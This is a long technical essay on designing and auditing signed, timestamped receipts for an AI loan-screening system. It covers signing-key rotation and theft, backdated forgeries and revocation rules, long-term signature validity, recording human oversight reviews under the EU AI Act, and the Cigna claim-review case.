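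Twelve characters are also too few for a secure fingerprint. To match an existing identifier, a forger would have to generate about 4 × 10²⁰ keys, which is impractical for almost anyone. But a dishonest lender could search for two keys of its own that share an identifier, which takes only a few tens of billions of attempts. A powerful computer could manage that, so auditors should compare whole keys.

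With Gomes Marques's fixed company code, the lender keeps its name for good. Keys A and B then share one identifier, although RFC 7517, the specification for published key lists, recommends a different identifier for each key in a list. The key thumbprint has to distinguish them. For an Ed25519 key, the calculation is:

```
thumbprint = SHA-256({"crv":"Ed25519","kty":"OKP","x":"<public key>"})
```

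The signing service computes the thumbprint and discards any value the customer supplies. The auditor's software can then search the lender's keys for the one with that thumbprint and use it to check the signature. Receipts from before version 08 of the draft may lack the thumbprint. For those, the auditor can try key A and then key B, which is safe as long as both keys belong to the lender.

If a lender's audit pack contains only its current key, an ordinary rotation can look like forgery. The auditor's software looks up the legal-entity code, finds B, and compares B's thumbprint with the one in the receipt for 3 March. They differ, so the software must reject the receipt. Gomes Marques has verifiers report "invalid" when a check fails and "unverifiable" when they cannot complete it, for example because a key is missing. A signing key that has changed since the receipt was issued counts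 as "invalid", so an honest lender with an incomplete key list gets the same verdict as a forger.

It is best for the lender to have a permanent name and a separate fingerprint for each key. Farley comes close to this for agents. An agent's signed manifest contains an identifier, a public key and the previous version's number, so a new version can introduce a new key. But a version number, unlike a digest, does not show what the previous version contained.

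### A key copied before its replacement

Suppose the lender discovers on 2 April that an intruder copied key A on 10 March, a week before the rotation. The lender destroyed its own copy on 17 March, but the intruder can use the stolen copy to produce valid signatures indefinitely.

The receipt for the threshold change can still be trusted because the lender had it timestamped on 3 March, a week before the thief had the key. Without the timestamp, it would be as doubtful as any other, since the thief could sign a receipt in April and date it 3 March. In *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, Chueayen (2026) concedes that a later theft casts doubt on earlier receipts in his own format, and that nothing in the receipts can resolve that doubt.

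The loan refusal on 12 March is harder to verify. Its action receipt also carries A's signature and a timestamp from the same day, but by then the thief had the key and could have signed a forgery and had it timestamped, so the receipt needs support from evidence that does not depend on A. The lender may have the refusal letter it sent, and the credit bureau may have logged the enquiry. The custodian may also be able to show that the receipt arrived through the lender's account, which has its own login.

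The chain also gives some support, because B's first receipt links back to the last one A signed. The lender's own software therefore treated the refusal as part of its history on 17 March, more than two weeks before anyone knew of the theft. This is weaker evidence if the intruder could also write to the chain. In April the lender should compare every receipt from 10 to 17 March with its other records and sign a list of those it confirms. An auditor should treat that list as a statement made in April by an interested party.

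The theft also undermines the rotation, because the lender used A to endorse B a week after the thief obtained A. The thief could have generated a rival key, endorsed it with A and signed an acceptance with it, and an auditor who knows only A would see two equally valid successors. The dates may not show which is genuine, because the thief could have done this on 11 March and appear to have come first. If the intruder was still in the lender's system on 17 March, B may not be safe either. The lender therefore needs a third key, created on a clean machine, and a way to introduce it that depends on neither A nor B.

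### Testing the revocation rule

Gomes Marques requires an issuer that suspects a key has been stolen to publish a revocation notice with the key, the time of the suspected theft and the chain head at that time. The key stays in the issuer's published list, marked with the time of revocation. Verifiers must reject any receipt signed with that key if its stated time of issue is at or after the time of revocation. If the issuer gives 10 March as the time, verifiers reject anything the thief signs and dates 10 March or later.

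But the thief can put any date on a receipt. On 20 April the thief signs one dated 5 March, which records that the threshold went back to 0.70. The thief gives receipt 3 as the predecessor, copies the other required digests from genuine receipts, and obtains a timestamp token on 20 April. If the applicant's lawyer believed the forged receipt, the refusal on 12 March would look like a malfunction.

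The forgery passes every check that Gomes Marques makes compulsory for such a receipt. The signature and thumbprint match key A, the link to receipt 3 is correct, the token is genuine, and the date is not in the future. The receipt also passes the revocation check because its stated date, 5 March, is before the revocation on 10 March. The draft forbids issuers to backdate receipts, but a thief will ignore that rule.

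The rule on stated times also rejects honest receipts:

| Receipt signed with key A | Stated date | Timestamp token | Result under the draft's rule | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold change | 3 March | 3 March | Accept | Accept |
| Loan refusal | 12 March | 12 March | Reject | Look for other support |
| Thief's receipt made on 11 March | 11 March | 11 March | Reject | Look for other support, and find none |
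| Thief's receipt made on 20 April | 5 March | 20 April | Accept | Reject |

The simplest correction is to compare the time of revocation with the time on the token. A legitimate receipt and its token should be seconds apart, so a gap of 46 days should be enough to reject the receipt. Receipts that carry only an OpenTimestamps proof need a tolerance of seven days.

The auditor can also use the chain head in the revocation notice. The software follows the links backwards from that head and accepts only the receipts it finds, since those must have existed when the lender's chain reached the head. The forgery and the lender's genuine next receipt both link back to receipt 3, but only the genuine one is on the path from the head, so the software never finds the forgery. Gomes Marques requires the notice to include the head, but the mandatory checks do not use it. The head is useful only if it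 also has an outside timestamp from before the theft.

Farley's draft offers less. It warns that a theft makes every receipt signed with the key suspect, and recommends that issuers publish a start and end date for each key. However, a thief can backdate a receipt to fall within those dates, so they don't expose the forgery. Chueayen treats key distribution, rotation and revocation as out of scope, as well as whether a key was valid at some past time, and suggests that outside logs or witnesses could fill the gap.

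A lender can abuse revocation too. Suppose it regrets raising the threshold and falsely announces that somebody copied key A on 1 March. Under the draft's rule, its receipt for 3 March no longer counts. An auditor should ask for evidence of the theft and its date, such as a police report or a notice to the regulator. The lender should not be able to use revocation to escape receipts that hurt it, though revocation is a good reason to doubt receipts that help it.

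### Microsoft's 2016 signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the e-mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior US officials. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge login tokens, which are signed statements that identify a user to a server. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major security incidents, examined the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

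Microsoft had rotated the signing keys for its consumer accounts by hand. According to the Board, it stopped rotating them in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to that process, and had no automatic system to warn staff about ageing keys. The 2016 key had been due for retirement in March 2021, but Microsoft's servers still accepted it two years later. A flaw in how the servers checked tokens also meant that a key for consumer accounts could open the mailboxes of companies and government departments.

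Microsoft could not establish how or when the group obtained the key. In September 2023 it suggested that a crash report from 2021 had exposed the key, but later acknowledged that it had found no crash report containing the key. Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown the theft. The State Department discovered the intrusion through mailbox access records that came with a more expensive Microsoft licence.

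Microsoft's servers should have refused the old key for every new login token, whereas an auditor has to keep accepting a retired key for old receipts. The record-keeping problem is the same, though. Like a nightly heartbeat, a rotation schedule makes gaps visible, so anyone who checked could have noticed a missing rotation receipt in 2021. A "key_purpose" field would have recorded that the key was for consumer accounts, although the servers would still have had to enforce that restriction.

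If a lender does not know when its key was stolen, it cannot say when the doubtful period starts, so every receipt the key ever signed needs other support. For a seven-year-old key, that could be seven years of records, while a lender that replaces its key every three months would have to defend only three months of them.

### Deciding who can name the next key

The current key usually authorizes its successor, so a thief who has the current key can choose the next one. WebOfTrust's *pre rotation* explains that the thief could then take over the victim's identity completely. To prevent this, rotation must require something the thief does not have.

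Trust over IP's *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)*, a specification from a group that works on digital identity, does this by committing to each key in advance. The owner keeps a separate hash chain of key changes. Each entry contains the current public key and a digest of the next one:

```
12 January:  public key A, digest of public key B    (signed with A)
17 March:    public key B, digest of public key C    (signed with B)
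```

Key B exists from January, but the lender keeps it on a separate device and publishes only its digest. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Next Key Configuration Commitment*, a page from KERI's earlier development, the keys behind the digest must sign the rotation that reveals them. The thief who copies A on 10 March can forge receipts but cannot install a rival key, because no rival key matches the digest from January. The commitment can also cover several keys and how many of them must sign, so that stealing one is not enough to rotate to a new key.

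Rotating from A to B works only if the thief has not also taken B, so the lender gains nothing by storing both keys on the same server. Rotation also does not identify the receipts that the thief forged with A beforehand. If the lender loses B, it can never rotate again under the same identity, so it needs a backup of B in a second safe place.

Trust over IP's *KERI V1.1* (2026) treats attacks on current keys and attacks on retired ones separately. A thief who steals B after its retirement could still write a different entry for 17 March, with a digest of the thief's own next key. KERI relies on outsiders to prevent this. The owner chooses witnesses, who sign each entry they receive. The people who rely on the entries choose watchers, who keep the first version they see and reject any other. Two signed versions of one entry prove that something is wrong, but Trust over IP acknowledges that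 a watcher may not be able to tell whether a thief signed one of them or the owner dishonestly signed both. Anyone relying on the entries must stop trusting the identity until its owner has resolved the conflict.

The lender could benefit from the idea without adopting all of KERI by adding a "next_key_digest" field to its first receipt and every rotation receipt, and having those receipts timestamped. The field adds 32 bytes to each receipt.

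An offline root key is a more familiar alternative. The lender generates one long-lived key on a computer that never connects to a network, locks it in a safe, and uses it only to sign the list of working keys. When the lender learns of the theft in April, it takes out the root key, revokes A and B, and names the third key. The auditor needs to obtain the root's public key reliably only once. However, thieves have a strong reason to target the root key, and an employee with access to the safe could misuse it. The Update Framework lets its users assign the root role to several keys and require signatures from a minimum number of them.

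Publication also protects the lender. If the lender sends B's thumbprint to the custodian and its external auditor on 17 March, any rival key a thief presents later will conflict with both their records. A thief who presents a rival key earlier, on 11 March, might persuade the custodian to accept it, but the lender would discover it when trying to register B. The custodian should therefore confirm each new key through a known contact at the lender rather than rely on A's signature alone.

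Finally, the lender can make the key harder to copy by using a hardware security module, a device that generates a private key, signs with it and is built never to release it. An intruder who controls the computer connected to the module can still make it sign false receipts, but only until the lender cuts off access. Someone with a copy of A, by contrast, could still produce backdated receipts years later. Some modules also count or log their signatures. If the module made 4,212 signatures in March and the lender has 4,205 receipts, the lender has seven signatures to explain.

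### Signatures that outlast their algorithms

Someone may need to verify a receipt long after its signing key has been replaced. The longest fixed retention period in Gomes Marques's draft is 2,192 days, or six years, which comes from US rules for health records and securities brokers. Issuers must keep their public keys for the whole period. A lender that rotates its key every year would keep about seven Ed25519 public keys of 32 bytes each.

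Ed25519 may not stay secure for as long as the records are kept. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out a private key from the public one, and anyone with such a computer could then sign receipts in the lender's name and backdate them to 2026. Farley estimates that a quantum attacker would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find an input that produces a given SHA-256 digest, so the hash chain would remain secure even if the signatures could be forged.

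Both drafts therefore allow ML-DSA-65, a signature algorithm that the US standards institute NIST published in 2024 to resist attacks by quantum computers. A rotation is the natural time to switch, and Farley's tests include a chain that starts with Ed25519 and continues with ML-DSA-65. An ML-DSA-65 signature takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. A lender that signs one heartbeat a night would produce about 1.2 megabytes of ML-DSA-65 signatures a year.

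Switching algorithms protects only new receipts. Gomes Marques tells verifiers to judge an old receipt by the algorithms that were acceptable at its stated time of issue. This rule has the same weakness as the revocation rule, because somebody who has broken Ed25519 can backdate a forgery to a year when it was still safe. The auditor again needs outside evidence that the receipt existed before the algorithm was broken.

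A timestamp token provides that evidence if the lender has it stamped again before the token's signature algorithm weakens. *Evidence Record Syntax* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), published as RFC 4998, defines a format for doing this repeatedly, with each new token covering the previous one. In 2040 an auditor can check the newest token with current algorithms and work backwards, confirming that each older token existed before its algorithm became unsafe.

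If the digest algorithm, SHA-256, were failing, a new timestamp token over the old one would not be enough, because a forger might construct a different receipt with the same digest. The lender would have to compute new digests of the original receipts with a stronger algorithm and have those timestamped together with the earlier tokens. It would have to do the same for the documents that receipts refer to by digest, including the configuration manifests, the threshold files and the test report from February. If the lender has kept the receipts but lost those documents, it cannot renew the link between them.

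## Recording human oversight reviews

The lender's software can automatically detect a new threshold or key, but not whether an employee thought about a loan application. A receipt for an oversight review therefore depends on what people enter and on traces of their work, such as when they opened a file, so a careless review can leave almost the same receipt as a careful one.

### Four events that people call a review

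"Reviewed by staff-0417" could describe any of four events, and each needs different details in its receipt.

| Event | Example at the lender | What its receipt needs in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A credit officer approves a refusal letter before the system sends it | Digest of the exact letter the officer saw, and an approval time before the sending time |
| Override of an output | An officer accepts an applicant whom the system would have refused | The system's output, the officer's decision and the reason |
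| Halt | A manager stops the system after it gives 30 applicants the same score | Time of the order, time the system stopped, what happened to unfinished applications, and who allowed the restart |
| Later examination of a sample | An officer re-examines 40 refusals from the past three weeks | How many cases there were, how the lender chose the 40, and the verdict on each |

An approval is useful only if the auditor can find it. The Asqav profile's receipt type for code written by AI agents has an optional field that points to a person's approval. Gomes Marques describes the field as free text that the signing service never checks, so it proves only that somebody had entered the reference by the time of signing. The lender should cite the digest of the approval receipt instead, as it does for configuration changes.

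The lender should count the outputs its staff accepted as well as those they changed, so that it can compare overrides with the total. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where patients receive late follow-up after doctors used an AI tool to draft their notes. The investigators want to know how often doctors accepted a draft with minimal edits, which they could not learn from a log of overrides alone.

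A halt has two times, the time of the order and the time of the system's last decision, because software rarely stops at once. If the manager gives the order at 14:02 and the system makes its last decision at 14:09, someone has to review the decisions from those seven minutes.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The EU AI Act requires the provider to make oversight possible and the deployer to find suitable people to do it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of what the Act calls *automation bias*, the tendency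 to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

Article 14 covers overrides and halts directly. For most systems, it does not require a person to approve each decision or examine a sample afterwards. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the provider identifies them before release.

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The 2026 amendment weakened a more general duty in Article 4. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI and need only support them in learning. The stricter wording for overseers of high-risk systems remains and will apply to the lender from December 2027.

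Receipts can support some parts of Article 26(2) better than others:

| Requirement | What a receipt can support | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The lender assigned this officer to these cases on this date | That the officer had time set aside for them |
| Competence | The officer's results on test cases | Good judgement on cases unlike the tests |
| Training | The course, its date and a digest of its materials | That the officer learned anything |
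| Authority | Earlier overrides by this officer took effect | That the officer felt free to overrule the system again |
| Support | The number of cases and the time allowed | That nobody pressed the officer to hurry |

Gomes Marques's Asqav profile covers review triggers and records, but leaves the reviewer's competence, training, authority and support to the deployer. Beshane likewise writes that logging can support oversight but does not satisfy Article 14 by itself.

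Article 26 also requires deployers to keep a system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An officer's typed verdict may not count as an automatically generated log. Six months is also short for the lender's purposes, because the system refused the applicant on 12 March and the lender could delete the record in mid-September, the month of the complaint. Banks and similar institutions keep these logs under financial services law, which may require a longer period.

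### Two people for biometric identification

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Many of the most likely users work in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where the rule does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

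artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires the logs to record the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced the match and the verifiers' identities. A single receipt with two names would identify the verifiers but would be poor evidence that they worked separately. It is better for each person to sign a receipt before seeing the other's verdict, and for the software to record when it revealed the verdicts. Even then, the two could have discussed the match in person.

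### The lender's receipt for 24 March

On 24 March a credit officer examines refusals that the new threshold kept away from staff. Between 3 and 23 March the system refused 118 applicants who scored above the old threshold of 0.70. The officer examines 40 of these refusals in 50 minutes and overrules 3. Besides the usual issuer, key and chain fields, the receipt contains:

```json
{
  "type": "example-lender:oversight_review",
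  "review_kind": "later_sample",
  "system_id": "loan-screening-1",
  "cases_available": 118,
  "case_list": "sha256:6f0a...91ce",
  "selection": "Random, using a Bitcoin block named in advance",
  "cases_reviewed": 40,
  "shown_to_reviewer": ["application", "letter", "credit report", "score"],
  "reviewer": "rev-7c41",
  "reviewer_role": "credit officer",
  "reviewer_authority": "May reverse refusals up to EUR 25,000",
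  "started_at": "2026-03-24T13:05:00Z",
  "ended_at": "2026-03-24T13:55:00Z",
  "upheld": 37,
  "overruled": 3,
  "verdicts_and_reasons": "sha256:c91e...7b08",
  "follow_up_due": "2026-03-31"
}
```

The selection matters because a lender could choose the 40 easiest cases. To prevent this, its software signs a receipt on 23 March with the digest of the list of 118 cases and the number of a Bitcoin block that does not exist yet. When that block appears the next morning, the software computes a rank for each case and takes the 40 lowest:

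```
rank = SHA-256(block digest || application number)
```

An auditor with the list can repeat the draw. The lender could still have left an awkward case off the list, so the auditor should also compare the list with the action receipts.

The receipt records that the officer saw the system's score, which may have influenced the verdicts. The lender could hide the score in a random half of the cases until the officer has entered a verdict. If the officer then overrules many more refusals in that half, the score is probably influencing the verdicts in the other half.

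Many systems prompt for a written reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the machine's output, which makes agreeing quicker. The lender's software could also prompt for a reason in five upheld cases, chosen after the officer has entered the verdicts. These written reasons may name applicants, so the receipt contains only a digest of the reasons.

The officer cannot know at 13:55 what will happen next, so later receipts should record the new decisions for the three applicants and what the lender did about the refusals outside the sample. If the officer overruled 3 of 40, a reasonable estimate is that they would overrule about 6 of the other 78. Because the sample is small, the number could be anywhere from none to 18, with 95% confidence. A lender that corrects only the three refusals has probably left several other applicants with the wrong decision.

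### What 75 seconds a case can show

The officer reviewed the cases in 50 minutes, an average of 75 seconds each. Reading a 300-word letter at 240 words a minute takes 75 seconds. If every file contained a letter that long, an officer reading at that speed could not have read every letter and also studied every credit report.

The software should record when the officer opened each file and entered each verdict, and keep those times with the reasons. The 75-second average doesn't show how the officer divided the time, since thirty seconds on each upheld case and ten and a half minutes on each overruled one would give the same average. It also doesn't show that the reviews were too short, because an experienced officer may need only 20 seconds to see that an applicant has stopped repaying four other loans. Nor does it show that the officer was paying attention, because an officer can leave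 a file open while doing something else.

The auditor can also compare the verdicts with earlier ones. In the February test, the new threshold would have let the software refuse at most 62 applications that staff had reviewed in January. Staff had accepted 9 of them, or at least 14.5%. In March the officer overruled only 3 of 40, or 7.5%. That might mean the officer was less careful than the staff in January, but an equally careful officer would overrule three or fewer about 15% of the time. If the next few reviews also have low overrule rates, the lender should investigate.

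### Connecting a review to a person

The identifier "rev-7c41" is only as reliable as the method the software used to obtain it. Beshane states that the RuntimeGuard-AI prototype does not authenticate the user identity a caller supplies. It records a digest of the claimed identity, so tampering with the record would be detectable whether or not the claim was true.

| How the officer enters the review | What the auditor can conclude | Who could still create a false record |
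|---|---|---|
| Shared team account | Somebody who knew the password entered it | Anybody on the team |
| Individual login | Somebody logged in as this officer | A colleague who borrows the password, or an administrator who resets it |
| Signature from the officer's own device | This device signed exactly this record | Somebody who has the device and its PIN, or a lender that registered a device it kept |

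A shared account is nearly useless for identifying the reviewer, because the auditor cannot tell whether the person who approved the threshold also reviewed its effects. An individual login is enough for most purposes, especially with a second factor such as a code on a phone. But the lender controls the login records, so in a dispute the auditor must again rely on the lender's word.

For a device signature, the officer could use the kind of plug-in security key that people use to log in to websites. At login, a website sends the key a random challenge, and the key signs the challenge after its owner enters a PIN and touches the key. The review software can send the digest of the finished review in place of the random challenge. It then adds the officer's signature to the payload, and the lender's key signs the whole receipt. The security key also signs some login data along with the challenge,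 and the lender must keep that data because nobody can check the signature without it.

The officer's signature also protects the officer. If a manager later changes "overruled" from 3 to 0, the lender can sign the altered receipt again but cannot produce the officer's signature for it. The signature would also help after the theft that the lender discovered in April, when it could no longer trust key A or key B, because the officer's key depends on neither.

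These devices usually have no screen, so the officer cannot see what they are signing, and dishonest software could display one review and submit the digest of another. The auditor also needs to know that the device belonged to the officer, so the lender could have the officer register it directly with the custodian. One signature per batch is better than one per case, because an officer who has to touch a key 40 times will soon do it without thinking.

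### Missed reviews

An auditor who finds no review receipt cannot tell whether nobody did the review or somebody removed the receipt. Gomes Marques addresses this with a rule for every action that received the verdict "allow" and that the deployer's risk documentation marks as needing human oversight. A designated person must review the action's receipt within the period required by national law. If nobody does, the deployer must sign a lifecycle receipt that records the missed review and a reason code.

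Suppose the lender requires a sample review within 45 days of the last one. After 24 March, the next is due on 8 May, but staff do not do it until 11 May. The lender's scheduling software, not the officer, should issue the receipt as soon as the deadline passes:

```json
{
  "type": "example-lender:oversight_review_missed",
  "system_id": "loan-screening-1",
  "previous_review": "sha256:e27b...5d90",
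  "review_due": "2026-05-08T17:00:00Z",
  "reason_code": "reviewer_absent"
}
```

Other codes might be "no_reviewer_assigned", "too_many_cases" and "system_unavailable". A single "reviewer_absent" means little, but six "too_many_cases" in a row suggest that the lender is not giving its overseers the support Article 26(2) requires. The lender chooses the code, so an auditor should check it against staff rotas and caseloads.

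The Asqav rule has some gaps. The AI Act sets no deadline for reviewing an individual decision, and if national law sets none either, a review can never officially be late. The lender should set its own deadline and record it in the policy. The rule also does not cover actions with the verdict "observation", although no software checked them and they may need a person's attention more than checked actions do. The rule works badly with sampling too. If the lender's documentation marked all 118 refusals as needing oversight, the lender would have to sign missed-review receipts for the 78 that nobody examined, which would make the important ones hard to find. The documentation should instead require a review of the sample and state how the lender draws it.

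### Reviews of 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, signed claim denials in batches. Cigna's software, PxDx, compared the procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses that justified it, and sent the claim to a company doctor if they did not match. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took about ten seconds to deny 50.

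Laws and regulations in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the doctor's signature mattered. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At the average speed of about 1.2 seconds per claim, that would be about 40 hours of work.

Cigna (2023) replied in July that the media had misrepresented the process, which it described as a way to pay doctors faster. In a longer statement, Cigna said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and uses software that only matches codes, without AI. It also said that patients have already had the treatment when their claims are checked, that most pay nothing extra after a denial, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. According to Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report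 ‘riddled with factual errors’*, Cigna said that a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim and that at most 50 are sent at a time.

These points answer some of the criticism. Wrongly refusing a claim for a $350 blood test that has already been done is less serious than refusing surgery, and matching codes may need little medical judgement. But the 94% figure concerns the claims that no doctor saw, and the longer statement gives no review time to compare with the 1.2 seconds. A limit of 50 claims at a time is also consistent with the former doctor's account.

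Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd dismissed several claims but let part of the case proceed. At that stage, a judge considers only whether the allegations are plausible. The health plans required a medical director to decide whether a treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that this allowed its doctors to use the software, but the judge rejected its reading because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". When the two sides filed their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August, they were still taking testimony and proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class-action status by 29 October. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

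The public knows the review times because Cigna tracked its doctors' output and sent them a monthly spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A signature and a date alone would not have distinguished a 1.2-second review from a ten-minute one. The start and end times are therefore among the most valuable fields in the lender's receipt, and a lender with something to hide would be tempted to leave them out. Customer complaints are a poor substitute for recorded times, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

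### Attentive reviewers and biased advice

Reviewers who take their time can still fail to correct a faulty system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game in which they could repay borrowed money, and participants earned more if they chose applicants who did well.

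Of the participants, 460 decided alone and 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. Another 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The advice had only a weak effect. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. But the advice still changed the outcome. Participants without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI treated men and women about equally, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

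The researchers conclude that participants showed reluctance to follow the AI, not automation bias. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, so a high override rate does not prove good oversight. In the lender's case, somebody should check the three refusals the officer overruled as well as the 37 the officer upheld.

Unlike the lender's reviewers, participants in the experiment made decisions instead of checking finished ones, and they chose quickly between strangers for average earnings of about six euros in the hiring task and four in the lending task. But they were professionals from the right industries, and the sample was large. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. They were also unwilling to challenge their employers'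 guidelines. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

### Box-ticking and surveillance

Detailed records can make reviews worse by encouraging officers to meet the lender's measures instead of examining the files. An officer who knows that the lender counts and times reviews will complete them and keep each file open long enough. The records also show how fast employees work, how often they disagree with the system and when they take breaks, which a manager could use to set quotas. Cigna gave its doctors monthly spreadsheets showing how quickly they had cleared their cases, although it says they have no incentive to deny claims.

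Test cases are the best way to detect box-ticking. The lender adds four invented applications, each with an obviously wrong refusal, to a batch of 40. Suppose a careful officer spots each one 80% of the time and an officer who only glances at the files spots each one 20% of the time. The careful officer will miss all four in about one of every 600 batches, and the careless officer will miss all four in 41% of batches. Missing all four is therefore strong evidence of carelessness, but spotting at least one is weak evidence of care, because the careless officer will do that in 59% of batches.

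Before the review, the lender should sign a salted digest of the list of test cases, so that it cannot decide afterwards which ones counted. The receipt should also list the test results separately, because they would otherwise inflate the number of decisions overruled. Test cases cover only errors that the lender can think of, and officers may learn to recognise them.

A second reviewer who examines ten of the 40 cases without seeing the earlier verdicts can find errors that nobody anticipated. Agreement between the two reviewers can be misleading, though. If each upheld 92.5% of refusals at random, without reading the files, they would still agree 86% of the time. Two careful reviewers may also share a prejudice or trust the same misleading score. The method also takes staff time, so a small lender might use it only a few times a year.

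Aggregate reporting reduces surveillance because managers see figures for the whole team, while individual times stay in a restricted file. An aggregate can still expose a serious problem, as Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds did, but it can also hide one. If four officers spend 92.5 seconds on each case and a fifth spends 5, the team's average is still 75 seconds. In a team of two, each officer can work out the other's time from the average.

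Pseudonyms such as "rev-7c41" hide officers' identities from the custodian and from anyone else who obtains the receipts. A new pseudonym each quarter makes it harder to follow one person over several years. The officer's public key would show that the pseudonyms belong to the same person, so the signature should go in the restricted file, with only a digest in the receipt. Pseudonyms do not protect officers from their employer unless somebody else, such as a staff representative, keeps the list of names. The list must be kept as long as the receipts, because an auditor may need to question the officer. For biometric identification, the law requires the logs to identify the people who verified a match.

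Limits on using review records to appraise staff address the fear of surveillance most directly. The lender could agree with its staff to use the records to check the system and answer complaints, but not to set pay or quotas. This promise is hard to verify. Signing a receipt whenever somebody opens the restricted file would help, although it would not reveal a copy that a manager made earlier. If the lender used an AI system to rate its officers, that system might also be high-risk, since the Act's list includes uses in employment. Article 26(7) would then require the lender to tell the officers and their representatives before using it.

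A complete ban on using the records to judge individuals would go too far, because Article 26(2) makes the lender responsible for its reviewers' competence, and a lender barred from seeing individual results cannot notice an officer who misses every test case. A workable compromise is to show officers their own results first, which the EU Policy Lab also recommends as a way to improve their decisions. A compliance officer outside their chain of command would see individual results only after repeated failures, and the first response would be training. Some officers would probably still review more cautiously because they would know that somebody might look.

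## How an auditor reconstructs what happened

The applicant complains on 21 September 2026. The auditor who takes the case has never seen the lender's systems, and the employees who remember March have a stake in the outcome. The auditor therefore works mainly from an audit pack, which contains receipts and the files needed to check them. The pack should show which threshold was in force on 12 March, who approved it, and whether anyone reviewed the refusal.

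### What the audit pack contains

Gomes Marques lists what a pack must contain. For the lender, the main items are these:

| Item | What the lender supplies | What the auditor could not do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | Every receipt for the period, including those for loan decisions | Begin |
| Chain heads | The digest of the newest receipt at the start and at the end of the period | Notice receipts missing from either end |
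| Anchors | Timestamp tokens and OpenTimestamps proofs | Tell a receipt from March from one forged in April |
| Public keys | A, B and the third key, with evidence that they belong to the lender | Check signatures |
| Files behind the digests | Manifests, threshold files, the test report, case lists and verdicts | Learn what the digests stand for |
| Code vocabularies | The meaning of codes such as "too_many_cases" | Interpret a code whose definition has since changed |

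The list omits revocation notices, although the draft elsewhere tells verifiers to consult those supplied with the pack. Without them, the auditor would trust key A throughout March.

The lender signs the finished pack, but the public key for checking the signature is inside the pack, so the auditor should get the key's fingerprint from the custodian.

Gomes Marques also requires that anyone with the pack can run every check without the issuer's cooperation, an account or a fee. If only the lender's website could check the lender's receipts, the auditor would again have to rely on the lender's word. *CATP* (2026) describes a tool that authorises AI agents' actions on a local machine and issues receipts for them. Its verifier has to trust only a 113-byte public key obtained separately. Checking one receipt offline took a median of 174 milliseconds over 100 runs. At that speed, checking the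 118 refusals from which the lender drew its March sample would take about 21 seconds.

### The order of the checks

The auditor works in this order:

1. **Establish the key history.** A signature is no use until the auditor knows whose key made it and when that key was safe.
2. **Verify the signatures.** Anyone can invent a series of receipts with correct links, so the auditor first finds out which ones the lender's keys signed.
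3. **Check the chain and the anchors.** The timestamps separate what key A signed before the theft of 10 March from what anyone could have signed with it later.
4. **Look for gaps.** A missing heartbeat or an unexplained new policy digest may mean that a change to the threshold went unrecorded.
5. **Replay the configuration receipts** up to the moment of the refusal.
6. **Join the decision to the reviews.** The auditor needs the threshold first, because it determines whether the system should have referred the case to staff.

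The thief's forged receipt is dated 5 March, carries a valid signature, and records a change of the threshold back to 0.70. An auditor who starts the replay before comparing that date with the receipt's timestamp of 20 April would wrongly conclude that the system malfunctioned on 12 March.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a program that checks stored records of messages between organisations without contacting any of them. Alshammari and Bahsi ask organisations to keep every old public key with its dates of validity, an authenticated record of each rotation, and revocation records that give the effective time and any known period of compromise. Their prototype looks keys up in a stored list, which it assumes is authentic and complete. It does not check rotations or revocations, so the auditor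 still has to.

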